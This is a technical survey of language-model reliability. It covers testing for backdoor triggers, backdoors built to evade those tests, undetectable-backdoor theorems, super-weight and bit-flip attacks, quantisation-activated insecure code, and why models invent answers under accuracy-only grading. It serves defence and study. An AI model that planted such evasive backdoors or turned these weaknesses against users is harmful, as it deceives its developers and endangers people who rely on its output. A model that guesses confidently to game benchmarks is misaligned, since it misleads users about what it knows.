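Haselhorst and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on memorisation. They take a model they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a second, broader set of prompts and looks for the prompts on which their activations differ most.

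For the Harry Potter model, prompts with the trigger produced a difference 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, while near misses produced a difference about 3.7 standard deviations above it. Even the smaller difference can help a tester find the right subject. To measure this, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 as a perfect ranking. The Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with an average of 0.18 for a random order. A model with a fixed trigger like Microsoft's scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

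The method only works if the second set includes something close to the trigger. The researchers generated most of their prompts without reference to any backdoor but added a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. That argument is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

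A third approach, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of its base model, without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning has trained the model to treat a particular token as a trigger, the changes to the early-layer matrices that process that token should affect it unusually strongly.

Let Δ*W* be the change in one of these matrices and *x*(*k*) the base model's vector for token *k* at that layer. The length of Δ*W x*(*k*) measures how much the change affects the token. Averaging this length over the matrices in one part of a layer gives a raw score *σ*(*k*).

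Raw scores are almost useless by themselves, because every fine-tuning of the same base model affects many of the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for a handful of clean fine-tuned models, takes their mean *μ*(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) for each token, and calculates

*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

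The test takes each token's highest value across the early layers and reports the top-ranked token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. In one example, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The test picked out " ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A tester could then try likely phrases containing that word.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to new backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14 cases, the top token was part of the trigger. The cases covered six combinations of model and trigger, each trained two or three times, and all the models learned the same behaviour on questions about capital cities. No model in the study had more than half a billion parameters. The tester also needs the exact base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from it, whereas Microsoft's scanner needs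 only the suspect model.

A high score does not prove that a backdoor exists. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the test detects a side effect of the training rather than the backdoor's mechanism. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related weight-reading test ranked the trigger just as highly in these models, which had no backdoor. The tester therefore still has to run the model with the suspected phrase.

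Reading weights can also reveal the planted behaviour instead of the trigger. Bulut wrote a program that makes a one-page list of the tokens most affected by a change in weights, and asked a language model whether anything on it looked suspicious. This method flagged 40 of 47 models that redirected web requests and 7 of 320 clean ones. If one model in a thousand had such a backdoor, only about one in 27 flagged models would actually have it. The method found none of 48 backdoors that an attacker had added through small extra matrices, a popular way to fine-tune a model with little compute.

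In the same study, a simpler comparison of outputs did better. It involved running the base model and the suspect on six ordinary tasks and listing the tokens to which the suspect gave higher probability. The language model used this list to flag 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 in the extra matrices. A backdoor can therefore slightly change a model's probabilities even when its text looks normal, and a tester who sees only the text would miss the change.

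### Backdoors built to escape detection

The success rates above come mostly from backdoors that were not designed to evade the test. Khilar also trained some backdoors using knowledge of what the test computes. The test failed to identify the trigger in any of them, although the backdoors worked as well as before. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared tests based on weights, activations and outputs on a 4-billion-parameter model. Their best test ranked a word related to the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, but none of the tests withstood every attempt at evasion. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one evasion attack on their own method and could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, but they did not test other attacks.

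Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors escape every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. A test is efficient if its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

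Their first theorem concerns a tester who can only submit inputs and see the results. Like most of cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Under that assumption, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can find even one input on which it differs from the original. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Even a tester who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one.

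The second theorem holds even if the tester can see all the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two types of network with a single hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The dishonest trainer replaces these weights with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems that researchers believe are hard. For one type of network, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which newer forms of encryption rely. For the other, it is a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis.

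Language models have many layers, and training adjusts their weights throughout, so the second theorem does not cover them. The first theorem is about classifiers, but its method does not depend on what the original model does, so it should also work for a language model that testers can only query. Someone who examines the weights might still find such a backdoor, because the construction is not designed to hide the part that checks signatures. Both theorems also assume that the attacker controls how the model is built or trained. Somebody who can only place documents on the web does not have that control, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable.

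Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit on attackers who use poisoned data. Suppose that the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples *S*, which mark each input as a trigger or not. Let Train(*S*) be the resulting model and *B* a check of whether its backdoor responds to an input *x*. Then

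*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

is itself a program that has learned the attacker's rule, with an error rate no higher than the backdoor's own. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could run the same training and obtain an equally good copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the poisoned model cannot learn it either.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together, and when it was as hard as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender in the proof already has inputs that set off the backdoor. In practice, these might come from an investigation after an attack, but a tester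 who has never seen the backdoor respond would not have them.

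## Models broken by changing or rounding a few weights

A fault in a single important weight can ruin a model's output on almost any prompt. Some models depend so heavily on a few weights that setting one of them to zero leaves the model unable to write a sentence. Hardware errors and attackers can change these weights, and so can the routine rounding that makes a model small enough to run on cheaper machines.

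### One weight among billions

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70% to 35%. Guessing would score about 29%. They called the weight they had zeroed a super weight. When they kept it and removed the 7,000 other largest weights instead, some of them larger, it made little difference.

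| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other largest weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, its main effect restored | 50.09% | 720.57 |

For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, removing the weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold, shifting probability from words that carry meaning to common filler.

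The super weight is in an early layer, in a matrix called the down-projection, which compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. It multiplies an unusually large input and produces an enormous activation (one of the numbers that a layer passes on). Each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it, so the enormous value persists through the rest of the model. When the researchers removed the weight but put this value back, accuracy recovered only partly (last row of the table), so the weight must also matter in other ways.

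The same mechanism shows where to look. Each output of the matrix is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights:

*yⱼ* = Σₖ *Wⱼₖ xₖ*

If one input *xₖ* and one output *yⱼ* are both far larger than the rest, the product *Wⱼₖ xₖ* probably dominates the sum, which makes *Wⱼₖ* the candidate super weight. In Llama-7B, the input spike was at position 7,003 and the output spike at position 3,968, and together these positions identify one weight. Yu and colleagues removed that weight and repeated the search until the spikes had mostly disappeared. The search needs one short prompt and no test data. Most of the models they examined had three super weights or fewer, and none had more than six.

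### Newer models

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, mostly using positions published by Yu and colleagues. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. They then removed the two largest down-projection weights from each of five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with no measurable effect. They conclude that not all models have super weights. However, they chose the weights in these five models by size, which the 7,000-weight comparison had already shown to be a poor guide, so these models may still have super weights elsewhere.

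Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and sends each token to only a few of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 90% to 42%. Removing 10 of 15,677 experts from DeepSeek-R1 cut its average score on science, mathematics and coding tests from 75.6% to 1.8%. Removing randomly chosen experts had almost no effect on either model.

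A single weight is a much smaller target than a whole expert. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, searched several mixture-of-experts models for single weights that could destroy coherent text, and found them only in Qwen3. These weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Wesel suspects that the other models spread work more evenly among their experts during training, but did not test this. Some activation spikes appeared only with the original study's demonstration prompt and disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts, so searching with one prompt can produce false positives.

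*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in LLaDA-8B, a model with a different architecture that fills in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Removing one channel, a single position in the list of numbers passed between layers, made the model repeat itself endlessly. The same operation on Llama 3.1 8B reduced its accuracy only slightly.

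The apparent damage depends on the measure. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two weights from OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from under 10 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73% to 61%. To answer correctly on such a test, a model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than the other three, which it may still do when it can no longer write. DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse pattern, with perplexity rising only from 3.3 to 5.2 when its test scores collapsed.

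### One flipped bit

Computers store each weight as a row of bits. In the common 16-bit format, one bit gives the sign *s*, five give the exponent *e* and ten give the fraction *f*. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) show how flipping a single bit changes a weight of 0.5. Its exponent bits are 01110, or 14, which gives 2⁻¹. Flipping the highest exponent bit makes them 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead gives about 0.5005, and flipping the sign bit gives −0.5.

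The highest exponent bit is zero for every weight with an absolute value below 2, which covers most weights in a typical model. Flipping it usually multiplies the weight by 65,536. Another popular 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Most random flips do far less harm. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three language models, either in a weight or in an intermediate result, and measured accuracy on 13 tasks. The average loss never exceeded about five percentage points. A small average loss is still compatible with a few disastrous flips among many harmless ones, and one bit in sixteen is the highest exponent bit. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), randomly flipping three in every 10,000 bits occasionally wrecked OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit weights, and in some of these cases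 flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse.

An attacker would look for the most damaging bit rather than flip one at random. Guo and colleagues did this search, considering only flips that kept the weight within the normal range for its layer so that it would not look suspicious. They simulated the flips in seven models, including Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. In bfloat16, a single flip reduced each model's accuracy to zero on 100 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Llama 3.1 8B had at least 52 bits that could each push its score below guessing. It was among the models that survived the removal of their two largest weights, so a model that passes that test can still be broken by a single flip.

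### Errors in graphics memory

Guo and colleagues assumed that an attacker could flip the chosen bit. Rowhammer flips bits in real hardware by reading some rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows, which may belong to another user's program. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this to the memory of a separate graphics card, the kind of processor that runs most AI models. They produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000 and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

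They then used individual flips to damage five image classifiers with 16-bit weights: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight cut average accuracy from 71% to under 0.1% in the worst of 50 attempts, while flipping a fraction bit barely changed it. They didn't test language models, so the evidence for those comes from simulations such as Guo's. For the attack to work, the attacker had to share the card with the victim, and the card's error correction had to be off.

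NVIDIA recommends switching error correction on, but that is no longer sufficient. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, describes an attack that produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of card, compared with 16 in the first study. Error correction on these cards repairs one wrong bit in each block of 16 bytes, which holds eight 16-bit weights. It detects two wrong bits but cannot repair them, and three can go undetected or cause a false repair. With error correction on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour and let an ordinary user gain higher privileges on the machine. Those experiments did not target a model's weights, but an intruder with full control of a machine could change them without Rowhammer.

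Changing a few weights can do damage that is less obvious than gibberish. *LM-Fix* (2025) cites studies in which flipping 5 to 25 well-chosen bits made a model ignore its safety training, without any change to the user's prompt.

### Rounding every weight

Quantisation means storing weights with fewer bits, typically eight or four instead of 16. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but about 3.5 at four bits, which can fit on an ordinary graphics card. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, describe the common principle. The program divides the weights into blocks, finds the largest absolute value *s* in each block, divides every weight by *s*, and rounds the result to the nearest value *α* on a short fixed list. When the model runs, it uses

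*ŵ* = *s* × *α*

in place of the original weight. Suppose that *s* is 0.8 and the list consists of the sevenths from −1 to 1. A weight of 0.30 becomes 0.375 after division, rounds to 3/7 and returns as about 0.343. A weight of 0.36 also returns as 0.343. If the block had contained a weight of 8, both would have become zero. One very large weight can therefore erase the small ones around it. Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding worked much better if the program limited the other extreme weights but kept the super weight at its original precision.

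Because many different weights round to the same value, two models can behave differently at full precision and become identical once quantised. Egashira and colleagues showed that a malicious developer can exploit this. They produced models that wrote mostly secure code at full precision and mostly insecure code after quantisation. Unlike the backdoors planted through poisoned data, this attack needed no trigger in the prompt. The table gives the share of code completions without security flaws, in tests covering four types of flaw in Python.

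| Model | Original | Altered, full precision | Altered, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |

Three of the four altered models looked safer than the originals before quantisation, which might have encouraged people to download them. After quantisation, general benchmarks did little to reveal the problem. Phi-2's MMLU score, for example, was 53.8% at full precision and 51.1% at 8 bits. The same approach produced models that refused harmless requests or inserted a brand name into their answers, again only after quantisation.

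These experiments covered three simple rounding methods that users often apply themselves. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a follow-up from Egashira's group, extended the attack to GGUF, a widely used format with more complicated rounding that the original technique could not handle. Complicated rounding alone therefore does not prevent the attack. Both studies used models that someone had deliberately prepared for the attack, and they do not show that quantising an honest developer's model makes it malicious.

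### Testing the weights that will run

One way to test whether a model depends on a few weights is to use activation spikes across varied prompts to find suspect weights, set those weights to zero, and compare the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random weights. The tester should also have the model write full answers, because perplexity and multiple-choice scores can each miss a collapse.

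Bit flips need a separate test, and random sampling is unlikely to find the worst ones. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128 billion weight bits at 16 bits per weight. If only the 52 bits that Guo and colleagues found were critical, a tester would need over seven billion random flips for a 95% chance of hitting one. Their targeted search took tens of minutes, but it ranks bits by estimated damage and may overlook some critical ones.

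Checksums test whether the weights have changed. A program computes a short number from all the stored bits, and almost any change to them produces a different number. This would catch even the flips that Guo and colleagues kept within the normal range. A checksum on the downloaded file doesn't detect later errors in memory, so the check has to continue while the model runs. LM-Fix does this by comparing data from the running model with stored reference data. It detected up to 99% of single-bit faults and slowed the model by about 1–7.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest protecting only the more fragile parts, such as the down-projections, to save effort. After a fault, *BitFlipScope* (2025) can trace the damage to individual bits if a clean copy of the model is available, and otherwise to a block of layers.

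A matching checksum shows only that the weights are the ones the developer released. Egashira's altered models would pass this check, as would a model with a super weight. To detect harmful behaviour that appears after rounding, the tester has to repeat every evaluation, including the safety and security tests, on the quantised model that will run, because results for one format do not carry over to another. When users download a full-precision model and quantise it themselves, the developer may never have tested the version they run.

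## Invented answers to factual questions

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots without web search for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong answers.

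Although nobody had poisoned or damaged these models, they hallucinated their answers, as ChatGPT did when it invented court cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces such answers even when the training text contains no errors, and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing.

### From writing to judging

A base model can learn false statements from its training text. Kalai and colleagues exclude this cause by assuming that the text contains none, then ask how the model could still write something false.

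Their answer compares writing a text with judging one. Call the set of valid texts *V* and the set of plausible but false texts *E*, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for the number of texts in each. In the "is it valid?" test, half of the examples come from the same source as the training data, and half are false texts picked at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test. A probability above 1/|*E*| counts as a verdict of "valid", and anything lower counts as "false". Let errᵢᵢᵥ be the share of examples the model misjudges, and err the probability that a text it writes is false. Then

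err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies. For all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, *δ* is the difference between their total probability according to the model and their total probability in the source of the training data.

The proof considers the two ways a model can misjudge a text. If the model accepts a false text, it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|. That text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. If the model rejects valid texts, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. A calibrated model still assigns roughly the right total probability to low-probability texts, and valid texts can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, so the rest must go to false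 texts.

Training tends to make *δ* small. If a model gives its high-scoring texts too little probability in total, raising them all by the same factor would reduce the average −log *p* penalty, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that *δ* equals the steepness of the penalty as that factor changes, which is zero at a minimum. The argument requires only that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

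### An unseen birthday

Suppose the training data never mentions a certain person's birthday, and texts of this kind always give a date. Ignoring leap years, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is 2/364.

With nothing to go on, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It judges the false half of the test correctly and the valid half incorrectly, which makes errᵢᵢᵥ 0.5. No answer is above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The bound gives

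err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.995

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997, so in this case the bound is almost exact.

Adding admissions of ignorance to the training data only partly prevents invented answers. If half of the texts contained "I don't know", a calibrated model would output it half of the time and invent an answer the other half. It would match how often people decline to answer, without learning to decline when it lacks the fact.

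### Facts seen once

Real training data repeats some birthdays many times and omits others. To estimate how often a model will be asked a question whose answer is not in its training data, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that a randomly chosen training example contains a fact found nowhere else in the data is exactly the share of examples whose fact appears only once. The next example from the same source has about the same chance of containing a new fact.

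If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The precise version, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that are the only example answering their question, and *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with *N* allows for sampling error. With *s* at 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.0%. With one million examples it is only 7.7%, because the allowance for sampling error is still large.

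The bound cannot be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues describe a simple calibrated program whose error rate is at most *s* plus a similar small allowance. The program memorises every answer it sees and picks one at random for any question whose answer it has not seen.

The theorem also explains why models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, since the date appears in many documents. For questions like this, how often a fact appears matters more than how hard it is to understand.

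### When the answer is in the question

Models can also give wrong answers to questions that require no outside knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so it does not directly see the individual letters.

DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The first bound also applies to this kind of failure. If a model can't separate valid answers from false ones under any setting of its parameters, errᵢᵢᵥ stays high, and so does err.

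A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same predictions for what follows. If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible endings, it must get at least half of the cases wrong, however much text it trains on.

### Assumptions and objections

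The theorem about facts seen once assumes that every question has a single right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption. Many other facts follow patterns, and a model that has learned them can answer some questions it has never seen, such as which language people speak in an unfamiliar French village. The theorem also assumes error-free training data and one fixed wording for each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when either of these assumptions fails.

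The result applies only to base models because it depends on calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated. Later training can weaken calibration, and they argue that it should, because a model that never hallucinates cannot satisfy the bound with a small *δ*.

Kalai and colleagues dispute earlier papers' claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise says that models can avoid hallucinations by abstaining, but that their accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. The counterexample shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle,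 but not how to build a broadly useful chatbot that reliably recognises the gaps in its knowledge.

*Innovation* (2026), which derives further lower bounds on hallucination, identifies a weakness in a theorem that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. The theorem's error term grows with the size of the training data, so the bound guarantees nothing once the training data is large enough. Kalai and Vempala removed the problem by adding an assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements. The 2025 formula does not have this weakness, because its allowance for sampling error shrinks as *N* grows, but it relies on another strong assumption, that the right answers are random.

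### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers train base models further partly to reduce false answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, the tests developers use to measure progress undermine this goal by rewarding guesses. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

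Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but saying "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

Scoring models by accuracy alone can rank a model that makes more errors above one that makes fewer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy.

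Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they can favour guessing at each stage without intending to. This part of the argument is plausible, but it is based on how development generally works rather than on an experiment. Training on human approval can also reward a model for agreeing with the user.

### Making a wrong answer cost three points

The proposed alternative sets a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

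*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.) The average score becomes *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3.

| Chance of being right | Average score, right-or-wrong grading | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
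| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Abstains | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A test can create the same incentive on a different scale, without deducting points, by giving one point for a correct answer, three-quarters of a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer.

Exams for people have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If the penalty is unstated, a model has no basis for choosing between caution and guessing. If it is stated, the same model can do well at every threshold by changing how often it abstains.

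Experiments on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which a model writes two independent answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the grading rule, the remedy improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model had no reason to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead.

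All four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the remedy, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers a model chose to give were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. The experiment shows that open rubrics favour a model that abstains sensibly. No one has yet tested whether adopting these rubrics would lead developers to produce such models.

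### What AA-Omniscience measures

One current benchmark already charges for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks factual questions about business, the humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, health, law and software. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
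- The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, subtracts for wrong ones and leaves abstentions neutral, so equal numbers of right and wrong answers give zero.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

The net score is the rule from the previous section with a penalty of one point, or a threshold of 50%.

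In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy, with 79%, and net score, with 67. These two figures are enough to estimate its hallucination rate. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answered 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, and 12/21 is about 57%. The same calculation gives similar results at its lower settings:

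| Claude Fable 5.2 setting | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong answers (estimate) | Hallucination rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |
| Xhigh | 78% | 65 | 13% | 59% |
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 57% |

Because Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, Fable 5.2's true hallucination rate at the highest setting could be between about 51% and 63%. The Artificial Analysis summary gives hallucination rates only for the models with the lowest rates. Fable 5.2's absence from that group is consistent with the estimate but does not confirm it.

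Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. When it did not give the right answer, it nearly always abstained or gave only a partial answer. Its accuracy must have been about 68% or lower, and therefore below Fable 5.2's, because a higher accuracy at that hallucination rate would have given it a net score above 67, which no model had.

Which of the two is more reliable depends on how serious an error is. If Fable 5.2 gave the same answers under a penalty of three points, its score would drop from 67 to 43. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat that with an accuracy of only 50%. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the question stated the higher penalty, so 43 may not be the best it could score.

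A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A program that refused every question would have a hallucination rate, accuracy and net score of zero, so the hallucination rate needs to be read together with accuracy.

### Could the models have memorised the test?

Anyone can train a model on published benchmark questions, so Artificial Analysis also keeps some private. If models had memorised the published answers, they should score higher on the public questions. When version 1.1 came out in October 2026, the average net score across 86 models was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, so models ranked almost identically on both.

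This is good evidence that exposure to the public questions had not inflated the results overall. One model could still have a small advantage that doesn't show in the average, and the comparison covers only models available at the launch. It also tests only whether models had memorised the questions, not the facts needed to answer them. A model has to store facts from its training data to do well on this benchmark, so reducing hallucinations is in some tension with reducing memorisation.

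### Asking about things that do not exist

Fact-checking free-form answers is slow, and obscure subjects may have no reliable reference. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) avoid these problems by asking models about 62,411 invented concepts. Any information a model gives about such a concept is false, so a grader only has to decide whether the model abstained.

The invented concepts recombine real ones. Technical terms join parts of words, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule", and "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". Names of events, places and creative works combine a common pattern with a more specific phrase, as in the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" and the battle "Battle for Wagner". Every result that appeared in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, was discarded.

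The questions either asked whether the concept existed or assumed it did, for example by asking when it originated. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply as an abstention or not. On a sample of 120 replies, its labels agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters took the full test. On average, they invented information in 16.2% of replies when asked whether a concept existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Across all questions, Gemma 3 12B did so in 73.3% of replies and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. When asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Gemma described a disaster in North Tarrytown, New York.

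Jung and Gonen tested other models on smaller subsets. The table gives the hallucination rates of a selection on about a thousand invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
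| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Several of these models usually answered that a term did not exist when asked directly, but described it when the question assumed it existed. GPT-OSS wrongly confirmed the existence of only 4% of the terms but gave a false location for almost three-quarters of them. Testing a model with only one type of question would therefore give a misleading picture of it.

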